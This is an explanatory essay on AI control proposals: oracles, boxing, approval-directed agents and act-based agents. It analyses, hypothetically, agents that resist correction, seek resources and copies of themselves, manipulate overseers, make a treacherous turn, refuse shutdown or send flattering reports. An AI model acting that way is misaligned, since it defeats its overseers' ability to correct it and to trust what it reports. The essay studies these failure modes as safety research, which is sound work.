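# Approval-Directed and Act-Based Agents: Between Oracles and Goal-Directed AI

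## Oracles, goal-directed agents and the gap between them

An approval-directed agent is a proposed AI system that acts in the world without any long-term goal of its own, picking each action by how highly a human overseer would rate it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, introduced the idea in December 2014 and developed it over the next year or so. He was looking for something between two designs that already had a literature, the oracle and the goal-directed agent. An oracle only answers questions and leaves all action to people. A goal-directed agent picks actions for their expected effect on some outcome that its designers built or trained it to bring about. The common intuition that oracles are safer and goal-directed agents more useful is roughly right, but both parts need qualifying, and the qualifications explain why anyone looked for a third design.

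### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Much of the vocabulary comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which considers AI systems far more capable than people and sorts them into "castes". According to *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group on the book, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, and a sovereign acts autonomously to pursue objectives that may be very long-range.

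Engineers at a city water company could ask an oracle which pipes are likely to burst this winter, and it would give them a list. They could order a genie to replace the pipes in the northern district, and it would do the work and stop. A sovereign would run the network year after year with the standing aim of keeping leakage low. The term "sovereign" also covers modest roles. Grace points out that an AI doing an ordinary office job on its own initiative would count as one, and so would any human being, if humans were artificial.

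The borders between the castes are blurry. A genie that accepts the command "Keep leakage low until further notice" is hard to tell from a sovereign. Bostrom held that each caste could more or less emulate the others. For example, if engineers connect an oracle's answers to "which valve should open next?" directly to the valves, they have built a system that acts. So the castes differ more in how people try to keep control of them than in what they could ultimately do. A retrospective in Quillette (2024) applied the scheme to real products. It classed ChatGPT at its launch in November 2022 as an oracle, and the custom versions that OpenAI released a year later, which users could link to actions, as genies.

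*Oracle*, an entry on the AI safety website Arbital, classifies oracles differently, as a subtype of genie whose only task is to answer questions safely. The classification makes little difference, but it is a useful reminder that answering a question is also an action.

### Why an oracle might be safe

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's early paper *Thinking inside the box* (2012) examines and criticises various ways of controlling an oracle. Designers hope to rely on four safeguards.

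The oldest safeguard is confinement. The machine sits in a "box", with no network connection, no machinery to operate and, ideally, no physical route to the outside world except the channel that carries its answers. People assume a box so often that, as Arbital notes, they sometimes treat the study of oracles and of boxed oracles as the same subject.

A box doesn't restrict what comes through the answer channel, so designers also limit the output to answers. The channel might carry prose, a single number, or a choice from a short list. A narrower channel leaves less room for anything besides the answer, but it also limits what the answer can contain.

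The objective should also end with the answer. Suppose designers score the system only on the accuracy of this one reply. The score then cannot depend on whether the water company follows the advice or switches the machine off that evening, so the system gains nothing by influencing either decision.

Finally, a human decides whether to act on an oracle's answer. Asked how to reduce the number of leaks that residents report, an oracle might propose closing the phone line they use to report them. An engineer would see that this is useless and ask a better question.

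In Bostrom's terms, confinement and limited output are forms of "capability control" because they restrict what the system can do, whatever its aims. An objective that extends no further than giving the answer is "motivation selection", since it shapes those aims. The human decision is a check outside the machine, and it works only as well as the human understands the answer. For example, an engineer who builds from a blueprint that nobody at the company can follow has effectively let the oracle decide.

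Answers also affect the people who read them. If the system's score depends on anything that happens after somebody reads the answer, a manipulative answer may score better than an honest one, even if the system is boxed. Armstrong (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, proposed two remedies: a "counterfactual" oracle, which chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it, and a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which can transmit very little information. *Thinking inside the box* had already concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

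Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, challenged a more basic assumption, that an oracle needs no goals because it "just" answers questions. In a passage that *Superintelligence 15* quotes, he argued that a system able to answer very hard questions has to decide how to think, which includes planning what to learn, distilling what it observes, and picking one good answer from an enormous number of possibilities. He suggested that question-answering looks goal-free to people because their own optimisation happens in the background, as when a man glances at his watch and says "7:30" without feeling that he is pursuing anything.

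This argument seems right, and it refutes the claim that oracles involve no optimisation. But it does not show that every optimiser is equally worrying. A search for one good answer, scored on that answer, has a much narrower goal than a search for actions that will keep a water network in a certain state for decades. The narrower goal could still lead to harm. More computing power and data would improve most answers, so an oracle could gain from acquiring them before it replies, which is partly why it is kept in a box.

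Bostrom allowed that an oracle might be useful even if its goals differ from its users' goals. This is most plausible when people can check the oracle's answers, but the answers that are easiest to check may be the least useful. Arbital gives the example of an oracle that reports only whether a theorem has a proof in standard set theory. It might well be safe, but the site's editors could not see how to use it "to save the world".

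### Why people wanted something that acts

The fourth safeguard takes the most labor because a person has to review each recommendation. Suppose the water company's system recommends 10,000 valve adjustments a day and an engineer needs two minutes to read and judge each one. Reviewing them all would take about 333 hours a day, or about 42 engineers working eight-hour shifts, not counting the time to adjust the valves. Many of the recommendations would also be out of date by the time an engineer reached them.

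*Superintelligence 15* lists the drawbacks of human oversight in general terms. Oversight takes labour and could become a bottleneck as AI systems multiply. It also takes time, though how much depends heavily on the arrangement. A daily check on a system that does a vast number of tasks between checks adds little delay, while requiring a human to fully understand every internal decision would slow everything down. Oversight may also make systems too expensive to compete with more autonomous ones, even where its cost is small compared with the catastrophe it prevents. Grace thought this especially likely if the oversight served mostly to avoid terrible outcomes of low probability. In almost every year, such oversight would have no visible benefit.

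Some tasks do not break down into questions. *Automating supervision of AI delegates* compares using a tool with delegating to a person. A colleague who is given a complex job makes a range of decisions and reacts as circumstances change, without being told each possible course of action. An AI system that ran a company would have to work the same way over long periods, and the humans nominally in charge might know very little about its specific actions.

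Bostrom considered, as a compromise, a genie with a preview function, which describes what it is about to do and waits for consent. This helps with blatant mistakes, but Grace doubted that it would catch subtle ones. A large plan has too many complicated consequences to describe in a short conversation, so the genie has to summarise them, and the summary has to include the detail that would make the human object. If the genie's model of human values is wrong in a way the genie does not recognise as uncertain, it has no reason to include that detail.

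### What goes wrong with a goal

The obvious way to get a system that acts without constant supervision is to give it a goal. Suppose the water company builds an agent to minimise the number of leaks residents report over the next twelve months. The company wants fewer leaks, but the agent could reduce reports by making callers wait longer on the telephone line, which is cheaper than digging up roads to repair pipes.

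After a few weeks the engineers notice the queue and schedule a correction to the objective for Monday. Suppose the agent can model this and expects 400 reports over the year if the correction goes through, because the corrected system will answer the telephone, and 50 if it fails. By its current objective, blocking the correction is better by 350 reports. The agent therefore has a reason to resist correction even without fear of death or resentment of the engineers. Almost any wrong goal would create the same reason, since a corrected agent will usually do worse by the old standard.

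The same reasoning applies to resources. A larger budget, control of the telephone system and spare copies of itself on other machines would all help the agent keep the number of reports down. They would also help with most other objectives, so researchers expect capable agents with very different goals to seek many of the same things.

One might try to fix this by paying the agent to accept correction, adding a bonus to its score if the engineers go ahead. The size of the bonus turns out to be awkward. A bonus worth less than 350 reports leaves the agent better off blocking the engineers. A bonus worth more makes correction the preferred outcome, and the agent may then do something alarming in order to provoke it. Only at exactly 350 is the agent indifferent, and nobody will know the figure that precisely. (The argument assumes an agent that ranks every pair of outcomes. Some researchers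 look for a way out by dropping that assumption.)

A weak system with a bad objective just performs badly until somebody repairs it. The worry applies only to systems that select actions by their expected effect on an outcome and can anticipate and influence their engineers. For those systems, even a small error in the goal is a serious problem, because the system uses its competence against anyone who tries to correct it.

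### The gap, and the posts that tried to fill it

*Superintelligence 15* suggests that the castes vary along two dimensions: how far a system acts on a set of preferences, and how much ongoing control humans have over it. Grace considered these broadly substitutes, because the more people direct a machine, the less it has to direct itself. She allowed for exceptions, which she called "autonomous tools": systems that run on their own without aiming at any particular outcome. An example is a program that continually reads scientific papers and writes readable books about them. She thought such tools plausible only for a limited range of tasks, where a designer can supply the little direction they need in advance.

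Christiano's proposal falls close to that neglected area. He published the first version on 1 December 2014, a few weeks before Grace's group reached the chapter on oracles, and followed it on 21 December with a short post on where a sufficiently intelligent overseer might come from. Further posts appeared on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, which had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. *Abstract approval-direction* looks back on about a year of work since the first post, which places it near the end of 2015. The blog's index, dated 2 February 2016, lists both that post and the one that introduced "act-based agents", Christiano's term for approval-directed agents and two similar designs. *Concrete approval-directed agents*, also from 2015–2016, turned the idea into a procedure that Christiano said programmers could already code, though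 not yet with good results. He republished the first post in November 2018 with notes on where he had changed his mind.

The concrete version takes for granted "a powerful algorithm for episodic reinforcement learning". Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The system, or agent, receives an observation, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, nowadays usually a neural network. An episode is one self-contained run with a beginning and an end, such as a single game of chess. If an episode has T steps with rewards r₁, r₂, and so on up to r_T, training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of the sum

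r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T.

The sum includes nothing after step T, so the designer determines which consequences the training rewards by choosing where the episode ends. If the water agent's episode lasts a year, a valve setting gets credit for preventing a burst in November. If the episode is a single valve setting, scored immediately, the setting gets credit only for what the scorer can see or foresee at that point.

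Reward can also differ from what the designer wants. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) defines the "agent alignment problem" as creating agents that behave in accordance with their user's intentions, and mentions agents that exploit a bug in their simulator as an example of undesired behaviour. High reward in training does not show whether the finished policy contains something like a goal or a collection of habits that happened to score well.

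One piece of notation remains. The maximum of a set of scores is the highest score; the "argmax" is the option that earns it. If "repair" scores 0.4, "inspect" 0.9 and "wait" 0.7, the maximum is 0.9 and the argmax is "inspect". A goal-directed agent with a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome, chooses

a* = argmax over a of E[U | a],

that is, the action a for which the expected utility of what follows is highest. *Abstract approval-direction* keeps the argmax and changes what it ranges over. The agent chooses the action with the highest V(a), where V scores the action itself.

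## Choosing the action an overseer would rate highest

Christiano explained his rule with a human overseer called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a copy of the 2014 post, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Let V(a) be the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give action a after this long consideration. Arthur usually can't be sure what V(a) is, so it chooses

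a* = argmax over a of E[V(a)].

Suppose Arthur runs the water network and pressure is falling in one of the pipes. Arthur is confident that Hugh would rate "send an inspector" at 0.8. For "replace the valve", it estimates a 60% chance of a 0.9 rating and a 40% chance of a 0.4, which averages 0.7. "Keep callers on hold for longer" would get 0.05. Arthur sends the inspector because that action has the highest expected rating.

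Hugh doesn't have to rate any of these actions, because Arthur acts on a prediction of how Hugh would rate them, so one person can oversee many agents at once. The hypothetical Hugh can also have resources that the real one lacks, such as assistants, powerful computers, hindsight, or far more time than the decision would normally warrant.

The drawback is that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh. In chess, for example, Arthur plays the move that Hugh would believe to be strongest, even if a goal-directed program would calculate that another move is stronger. Arthur's decisions are therefore limited by the weaker of the two, and much of Christiano's later work was about strengthening Hugh.

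### Rating actions instead of futures

Consequences still matter under this rule, since Christiano advises Hugh to rate action a above action b if he expects a to have better consequences. The agent differs from a goal-directed one in whose expectations count. An agent that maximises expected utility U counts any way of getting a good score, including ways no human has thought of. Under V, a consequence counts only if Hugh would take it into account. The water company's earlier agent could exploit the telephone queue because nobody had thought to exclude it from the objective. Hugh wouldn't need to anticipate this, because he would be judging the proposal to lengthen the queue.

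Christiano compared the two formulas in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*. There he writes the expected utility that a goal-directed agent maximises as

E[U(w) | do(a)],

where w is a possible world. To define this quantity, a designer needs a probability distribution over possible worlds and an account of what it means to suppose that the agent does a. The second is a matter of long-running dispute in decision theory. E[V(a)] leaves both questions to Hugh, who would answer them during his reflection if they affected whether a was a good idea.

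Christiano admitted that this "feels like a bit of a cheat". He argued that a capable AI has to reason about consequences under either formula, so the computational problem remains, but the designers don't have to commit in advance to one philosophical account of it. This seems a fair description of what the move achieves, provided that Hugh's reflection is good enough.

Approval direction also requires less extraordinary reflection than "indirect normativity", Bostrom's term for describing what is good by describing how one would find out. Christiano (2012) tried to do this for an AI's goal in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He believed his was the first precise specification that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he did not consider it an adequate solution to the control problem.

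Outcomes are hard to judge because a possible future may last billions of years and contain societies as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano argued that a person would have to become radically different and wiser before they could evaluate such a future. But to evaluate an AI system's action well enough to guide it, an overseer needs to know everything the system knows, "and nothing more".

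His example has two boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. People could find out which if they reflected for long enough, but the AI has to choose now. Suppose that, given its evidence, there is a 70% chance that the diamond is in A. If the overseer would eventually discover the truth and rate the right box 1 and the wrong box 0, A's expected rating is 0.7 and B's is 0.3. If the overseer would instead stop after considering the same evidence for as long as the AI can, they would conclude that A is the better choice and rate it higher. The AI picks A in both cases, so the overseer's extra reflection doesn't improve its choice.

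The example works only if the overseer has all the evidence the AI has. If the AI has seen an X-ray showing the diamond in B and the overseer has not, the overseer will favour A. An AI that predicts this correctly will take A, the empty box. Requiring the overseer to know everything the system knows is much less demanding than requiring a verdict on the future of the universe, but it is still demanding if the system has read most of the world's engineering literature.

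### How to rate a risky bridge

In the diamond example, the overseer can know more than the agent without causing harm. In other cases, the extra knowledge can lead to a bad choice, depending on how the overseer uses the rating scale.

The 2014 post imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and it believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Hugh's policy is to give the best action a 1 and everything else a 0. If the bridge is sound, crossing gets 1 and the detour gets 0. If it is about to collapse, the ratings are reversed. From Arthur's position the expected ratings are

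crossing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

detour: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

Arthur crosses, accepting a 1% chance of disaster to avoid a slightly longer drive. Hugh's ratings are correct in every case, but they record only which action is best, not how much worse the other one is.

One of Christiano's remedies is for Hugh to rate the choice *ex ante*, based on what Arthur knew when it chose. With a 1% risk, the detour is the sensible choice even if the bridge happens to be safe, so the detour gets 1 and crossing gets 0. Crossing earns a high rating only if Arthur knows that the bridge is safe.

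The other remedy is to make the ratings reflect how good or bad the outcomes are. Say a safe crossing gets 1, a collapse 0 and the detour 0.999. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, which is now lower than the detour's. With these numbers, Arthur will cross only if it puts the chance of collapse below 0.1%.

Christiano thought Hugh should probably do both, though either remedy is harder than pointing to the best option. To rate *ex ante*, Hugh has to know what odds Arthur was working with. To rate by outcomes, he has to decide that a detour is a thousandth as bad as a collapse, and Arthur then averages Hugh's numbers exactly as a goal-directed agent averages utilities. So the rule still needs a utility scale, but Hugh can supply it one decision at a time.

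### Three ways to define approval

A programmer would eventually have to write code that refers to Hugh's approval. Since nobody in 2014 knew what an advanced AI system would look like inside, Christiano assumed a black box that did the difficult reasoning and asked how to define V with it. He considered three kinds of black box.

The easiest system to work with understands natural language and can assign a probability to any sentence. The programmer asks it what Hugh would answer if he understood the situation, was asked how good action a is on a scale from 0 to 1, and had a few hours to decide. The program repeats the question for every available action and chooses the one with the highest expected rating. To replace Hugh with a committee of engineers, the programmer edits the question. A present-day language model can answer a question in this form, although its answer may differ from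 what Hugh would say.

The other extreme is a "math intuition module", which can assign probabilities only to perfectly precise statements, such as "algorithm A returns output y on input x", so the programmer has to define Hugh and his reflection as a computation. Christiano had sketched definitions of this sort and was "pretty hesitant" about them, but he found it promising that any progress was possible in such an extreme case. He expected real systems to fall between the two extremes, sharing some but not all human concepts with their programmers.

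The third box learns a function from labelled examples, and Christiano was less comfortable with it. Arthur keeps a probabilistic model of two sequences, its observations and the approval values for each step. At each step, it takes the action with the highest expected approval for that step, then records its next observation. Hugh can at any time enter an approval value for any action at any step, including actions Arthur did not take, and Arthur updates its model on these values.

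Christiano compared this design with AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. Both would eventually learn that the number they are maximising is whatever a human types in. AIXI plans over many steps, so it has a reason to influence the typist, whereas Arthur considers only the approval for its current action. Christiano claimed that Arthur would therefore "make no effort to manipulate these judgments", but he still would not have used the design where the stakes were high. He later thought that the systems worth aiming for would learn almost everything by training, which makes the case he was least comfortable with the most relevant one.

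An action may change Hugh, so its rating can depend on whether he rates it before or after the change. The present Hugh would be appalled by a plan to brainwash him, even though he would be pleased with it once it had succeeded. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski (2018) presented approval-direction as a way to remove the incentive to manipulate people by putting their judgment inside the process that selects actions. In *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026), Steven Byrnes argued that human pride works in a similar way. Someone who takes pride in being honest will usually not trick an admired friend into thinking them honest, even if the trick might succeed, because they imagine what the friend would think of the trick while they are still considering it.

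The analogy gives some reason to think that a capable mind can work like this, but much less to think that engineers could build one on purpose. Byrnes said he did not know whether it led to a safe design. Both writers worried that the judge inside the agent would be a learned model of a person. Byrnes estimated that useful systems would need billions or trillions of plan evaluations, far more than people could make. Nobody knows what such an agent would do when the model and the person disagree.

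### Does the rule avoid lock-in?

Christiano claimed that approval-direction requires very few permanent commitments. A goal-directed AI may never correct a wrong goal on its own, and the same could be true of a bad decision theory, a bad attitude to infinite quantities, or bad priors (the probabilities it starts from before seeing any evidence). An approval-directed agent would do whatever Hugh most approved of when the problem arose. If he approved, it could look for flaws in its own design and change its reasoning, decision procedure or even its overseer.

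*Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) tests part of this claim mathematically. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box. Otherwise, it left the box empty.

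Under evidential decision theory, the choice is evidence about what the predictor did, so taking one box has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, while taking both has 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of the choice matter. The contents of the boxes are already fixed, so taking both yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the contents are.

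An approval-directed agent uses one of these theories to maximise its rating, and the overseer uses one to work out how good the action was. Oesterheld asked which theory would determine the choice if the two differed, and found that it depends on what the overseer looks at.

If the overseer counts the money before giving a rating, the rating depends only on the amount, and the overseer has nothing left to infer from the agent's choice. An evidential agent takes one box and a causal agent takes both, whatever the overseer believes about decision theory.

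Now suppose that the overseer sees only the action. An evidential overseer rates taking one box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000. Even a causal agent then takes one box, because its choice causes the rating. With a causal overseer, causal and evidential agents alike take both boxes, so the overseer's decision theory determines the choice.

So Christiano's claim holds for decision theory, provided the overseer rates the action before seeing the outcome. Oesterheld pointed out that this makes the ratings less accurate and may slow learning. It is also in tension with the hindsight that Christiano had offered the hypothetical Hugh, because when the overseer has seen the result, the agent's own decision theory determines the choice. The proof covers single decisions by an agent that has already learned about its world. Newcomb's problem matters in practice because, as Oesterheld noted,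 programs are easy to copy, and an agent that interacts with copies of itself faces choices with much the same structure.

Priors are harder to leave unspecified, because Arthur needs some to predict V at all. In a comment preserved on Arbital, Christiano reported Yudkowsky's objection that a predictor might conclude that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, apply this with the wrong values or priors, and do something fatal. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of what a human would approve of. If he is right, we can expect a good predictor to avoid the mistake, but a bad enough one could still make it.

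The overseer can also cause lock-in. Christiano expected simple overseers to approve of better ones, which would approve of still better ones, until the process reached the desired result. This requires each overseer to want improvements and to recognise them. An approval-directed agent gets its stability from its overseer, so if Hugh is sure that his first rating scheme is perfect, Arthur will help him keep it.

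### Does it fail gracefully?

Christiano's other main claim was that a small mistake in the specification probably would not make an approval-directed agent malicious. An agent with a flawed goal would pursue that goal with all its ability and have reason to hide the flaw. But if Hugh were too apathetic to evaluate proposals carefully, Arthur would just do its work half-heartedly, and people would soon notice unless Hugh had approved of actions that concealed the problem. Similarly, if Arthur turned out to be cleverer than expected, some of its cleverness would go unused.

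An apathetic overseer is less dangerous than a keen one with a blind spot, because Arthur picks the action with the highest rating, and that rating may be a mistake. Suppose that one in a thousand of the actions Arthur could consider is harmful but would get a perfect 1 from Hugh, while the best sound action gets 0.9. If Arthur compares five randomly chosen actions, the chance that it finds a harmful one is about 0.5%. If it compares 5,000, the chance is over 99%, even though Hugh is just as reliable. Ryan Carey made the general point in the Arbital discussion that actions close to acceptable human behaviour may well be acceptable too, but a system that optimises can end up at extremes that nobody foresaw.

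Approval-direction still has an advantage here, because a wrong rating applies to one action and Hugh can rate the next one differently. I would give this advantage more weight where mistakes are reversible, since a later rating can't undo a single overrated action that poisons the reservoir.

One of the problems Christiano lists would not lead to a graceful failure. A programmer trying to specify Hugh might accidentally specify another intelligent overseer with different aims. That overseer would have a reason to approve only of actions that look reasonable to the real Hugh, who would otherwise notice the bug and fix it. The system would behave well until good behaviour was no longer necessary, a pattern known as a "treacherous turn".

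He considered this unlikely, since a botched description of Hugh will probably not describe another mind of similar ability. That seems right for a typing error. He was more worried about learning from examples, where somebody else might enter approval values. Arthur's behaviour could change as soon as it expected such values to appear, and in the worst case this change could give the intruder access. He also listed two stranger possibilities. Arthur might come to believe that it is in a simulation run by someone trying to influence it, or the simplest explanation of Hugh's ratings might be a program that imitates them in order to steer Arthur.

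Christiano worried less about plain ignorance. Even a weak reasoner can learn that Hugh tends to approve of actions that get him candy and disapprove of actions that take control away from him. An agent that understood less than this would probably be inert. To address deeper misunderstandings, Hugh can give a high rating to the action "consult Hugh", but an agent that is confidently wrong sees no need to ask. Christiano therefore suggested that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him even if Arthur already knows the answer. Arthur will then also sometimes ask when it only thinks it knows.

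### What long reflection could do to Hugh

The rule refers to what Hugh would say after considering an action at length, and a person who thinks for long enough may change. The 2014 post suggests that the hypothetical Hugh might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. Arthur would then follow the ratings of someone whose priorities the real Hugh does not share. Christiano thought this problem was particularly severe for his earlier formalisation of indirect normativity, which relied on what he called a "truly outlandish" process of reflection.

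For approval-direction he proposed a much shorter process, such as a few hours at a desk under completely normal conditions. That leaves little time for a person's values to drift or for wholly unexpected lines of thought, and Arthur can more easily predict what the person would do. The smaller task of judging actions helps most here, because nobody could judge the whole future in a few hours.

But some actions take longer than an afternoon to understand. If Arthur proposes a treatment process based on chemistry that would take Hugh two years to learn, Hugh can only guess how good it is after a few hours. With two years he could give a better rating, but he would be less likely to still want what he wants today. Christiano proposed strengthening the overseer gradually, because small changes are more predictable and people could make each one with the help of the assistants they already had.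 At every stage, the current overseer would have to be able to tell whether the next one had become wiser or had merely changed its mind about what matters.

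## The act-based family and its tolerance of errors about people

In a post on Arbital, Christiano grouped approval-directed agents with two of his later designs as "act-based". An imitation learner takes the action the user would tell it to take. A narrow value learner takes the action the user would prefer, given what the user is currently trying to do. All three serve the user's short-term preferences about means and leave the user to connect those means to larger goals.

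### One appointment, three agents

Suppose Hugh has to meet a pipe contractor next week. He would like to meet on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, and he usually holds such meetings in his office at ten. The agent knows, but Hugh doesn't, that a bridge closure would send the contractor on a two-hour detour.

An imitation learner trained on Hugh's past instructions predicts that he would say "Tuesday at ten, my office", and books that time and place. It also copies Hugh's ignorance of the bridge.

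An approval-directed agent scores many possible actions, including some that Hugh has never taken. If the agent models Hugh as knowing about the bridge, a video call might get 0.9 and the office meeting 0.5. If it models him as not knowing, the office meeting may well score highest, which would mean a long drive for the contractor.

A narrow value learner infers from Hugh's behaviour that he wants to meet on Tuesday without causing other people much trouble. It then uses its own knowledge to achieve this, so it can suggest the video call even if Hugh would never have thought of it.

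Christiano uses scheduling an appointment as an example in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. He contrasts the narrow learner with an ambitious one, which learns what a person wants in the very long run and could keep pursuing it after the person's death. An ambitious learner might conclude that Hugh would be happier outside the water business and not book the meeting. The narrow learner would not pursue short-term goals wildly different from Hugh's, though it might correct what Hugh would recognise as mistakes.

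Christiano found the ambitious version theoretically appealing but very hard, and he did not see how to do it even with unlimited computing power. People give inconsistent answers even to simple questions about how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and an ambitious learner would also have to extrapolate to population ethics and to technologies nobody has imagined.

The obvious objection to the narrow version is that a clever enough machine could make far better long-term plans than people can, and people will want to use those plans. Christiano replied that some of people's instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or remaining in control of the machines they deploy, are clear enough to learn and still very useful. A narrow learner could use its full ability to pursue those goals. It could also help people make fewer errors while they deliberate, and people with many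 such assistants could carry out sophisticated plans one piece at a time.

The reply about resources uses the word "narrow" very broadly. Gathering resources was part of what made the leak-minimising agent dangerous, and here it is safe only if the agent has also learned what it means for the resources to stay under Hugh's control.

### How narrow is narrow?

Christiano illustrated the range of possible preferences with a machine choosing a chess move. Its user may think that castling looks best, which is a preference about the move itself. He may want to keep his bishop, which is about the move's consequences. He also wants to win the game, wants people to respect his research team if the machine wins, and wants to live a fulfilling life. The range also includes preferences about the individual steps of thought that produce the move.

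Preferences higher up the ladder give the machine more ways to succeed. A chess position usually offers a few dozen legal moves, and the machine can satisfy a preference about moves only by playing one of them. A machine built to win could also distract the opponent, and one whose goal is to earn respect for the research team need not play chess at all. Preferences near the top are also harder to learn, because a player reveals an opinion about moves dozens of times in a game but says little that is consistent about what would make his life fulfilling.

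Christiano thought act-based agents clearly differed from conventional ones, but he was unsure what the key difference was, at what scale errors do little harm, or at what scale learning is feasible. Part of the difficulty is that preferences at different scales are connected. In chess, the user likes castling because it helps him win, so a good model of his opinions about moves has to include a good deal about winning.

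### Preferences on reflection

In later discussions, readers asked whether "short-term preferences" meant whatever the user says he wants right now. Christiano distinguished preferences "as elicited" from preferences "on reflection" and said he meant the latter, which are what the user would want to happen in the near future if he had thought about it carefully and at length. One reader asked whether such a system would serve people junk food, since they enjoy it now and object only to its later effects. Christiano answered that he ranks near-term events largely by their later consequences, so those effects already count against junk food.

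The chess program AlphaZero provides a useful analogy. Its neural network suggests promising moves at a glance, and a search then explores many continuations before the program chooses. The glance is like a preference as elicited, and the result of the search is like a preference on reflection. With perfect reflection, the value of a move a would be

V(a) = P(win | a),

the true probability of winning after playing it. A program whose only goal is to win would also choose the move with the highest P(win | a). So if reflection were perfect, the act-based agent and the goal-directed agent would play the same moves. Christiano more or less accepted this. He said that "short" matters mainly for the ways in which an AI can fall short of a perfect estimate.

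Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of Christiano's proposals, suspected that Christiano was shifting the meaning of "short-term preferences". The preferences seemed very narrow when Christiano argued that the agents were safe, and much broader when he argued that they could compete with other AI systems. By then his examples included gaining flexible influence to use later. Christiano answered that the three designs were never meant to exceed their overseer's abilities, and that he intended them as components of a larger scheme in which each new agent learns from a person who already has AI assistants. This explains his intent, but Dai's request for a definition still seems fair, because it is much easier to believe that a rough understanding of Hugh is good enough for booking appointments than for acquiring influence.

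Reflection also complicates the off switch. Suppose Hugh presses it, and the agent predicts that after long thought he would want it to keep running. The agent stops if it follows his preferences as elicited, but may not if it follows his preferences on reflection. Christiano agreed that an act-based agent's willingness to accept correction depends on what its user would want on reflection. He expected a well-calibrated agent that refused correction to be right on average, but he also thought designers might want to make the agent always accept correction, in case it was wrong.

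### The crater

Christiano was optimistic mainly because act-based agents can misunderstand people quite badly without doing anything terrible. Even a very crude model of Hugh predicts that he would not approve of being killed, would not order it, and would not find it helpful for anything he is trying to do. All three designs therefore avoid killing him unless the model is wildly wrong or the framework has a serious flaw.

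He pictured the possible interpretations of human preferences as a landscape, with a "massive crater" of good-enough interpretations around the right one. An agent that starts anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and will not manipulate them. The user's answers then improve the agent's interpretation, so agents that start with different interpretations end up with the same one.

The leak-minimising agent could not tolerate even a slight error, because the error gave it a reason to block correction. By contrast, an act-based agent that wrongly believes Hugh likes early meetings will book a few at seven in the morning until he tells it to stop. This mistake is tolerable because the agent correctly believes that Hugh wants to be asked when there is doubt, dislikes being misled, and wants to be able to change his mind.

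The argument is more convincing for killing than for deception. Nothing in people's behaviour suggests that they welcome being killed, but they do flatter each other, round figures in a convenient direction and sometimes thank a colleague for sparing them bad news. A crude model might predict, perhaps correctly, that Hugh would approve of a cheerful summary of a bad week. If he receives enough of these summaries, he will stop noticing the errors he was supposed to correct.

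Today's language models support Christiano's premise about crude models, since they can readily predict that people object to being killed or tricked. The crater argument also depends on such predictions reliably governing what a system does, which the ability to make them does not show.

### Could a predictor learn the wrong lesson?

Yudkowsky feared that a learner would treat people as maximisers of some utility function and get the function wrong. Christiano had several reasons for expecting a learner to avoid this mistake.

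People have already discussed such disasters at length, so to avoid one, a learner only has to infer that someone who says "X would be a catastrophic mistake" will not do X. Christiano thought this much easier than modelling a person as approximately rational in pursuing goals, since such a model would also have to account for what the person says. He added that expected utility maximisation, taken literally, can hardly reproduce a single human decision. A learner that fits its data well would therefore have little reason to settle on it.

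He also argued that the learner doesn't have to get a strange case right the first time, as long as it notices that it is unsure. Suppose it is considering two hypotheses, that Hugh wants fewer reported leaks and that he wants fewer actual leaks. In an ordinary week, both predict that he will approve of repairing pipes. If the agent considers closing the telephone line, the first predicts that he will approve and the second that he will be furious, so the agent can see that it is unsure and ask him.

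This last reply is good, but it works only if something close to the truth is among the hypotheses. Jessica Taylor, who worked on AI alignment at the time, described how it could fail. A system might be very good at planning but only mediocre at working out what people are planning for. It would predict human plans well in training, where the aims are familiar, but later occasionally produce a competent plan for the wrong aim. Taylor was presenting the best case for an argument she did not fully accept. If she was right about the mechanism, a partly accurate predictor could be more dangerous than a crude one, because the crude one could not produce a competent plan at all.

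In the comments on Arbital, Carey objects to optimising because of how the agent uses its model. This objection is much weaker against a system that draws its actions from roughly the range of things people do.

A system can stay within the human range by "quantilizing", which means picking at random from, say, the top 10% of actions a person might take. Suppose one human action in 10,000 is disastrous. Even if all the disastrous actions are in the top 10%, they make up only one in 1,000 of the actions there, so the risk rises at most tenfold. The risk has no such limit for an agent that always takes the highest-rated action.

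Carey's objection therefore does not apply equally to all three members of the family. An imitation learner can do what it thinks Hugh would say, while an approval-directed agent has to search. Searching is useful because copying how a person does a job can be harder than doing it another way, but it gives up some of the protection that comes from behaving like a person.

### The pseudo-genie

Christiano and Yudkowsky had their most precise argument in the discussion attached to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*. That entry describes a genie that takes only orders of limited scope and can question its user before and during the work. Yudkowsky thought such a system might be much easier to build safely than one that decides for itself what is good in the long run. Christiano asked what advantage it had over an act-based agent.

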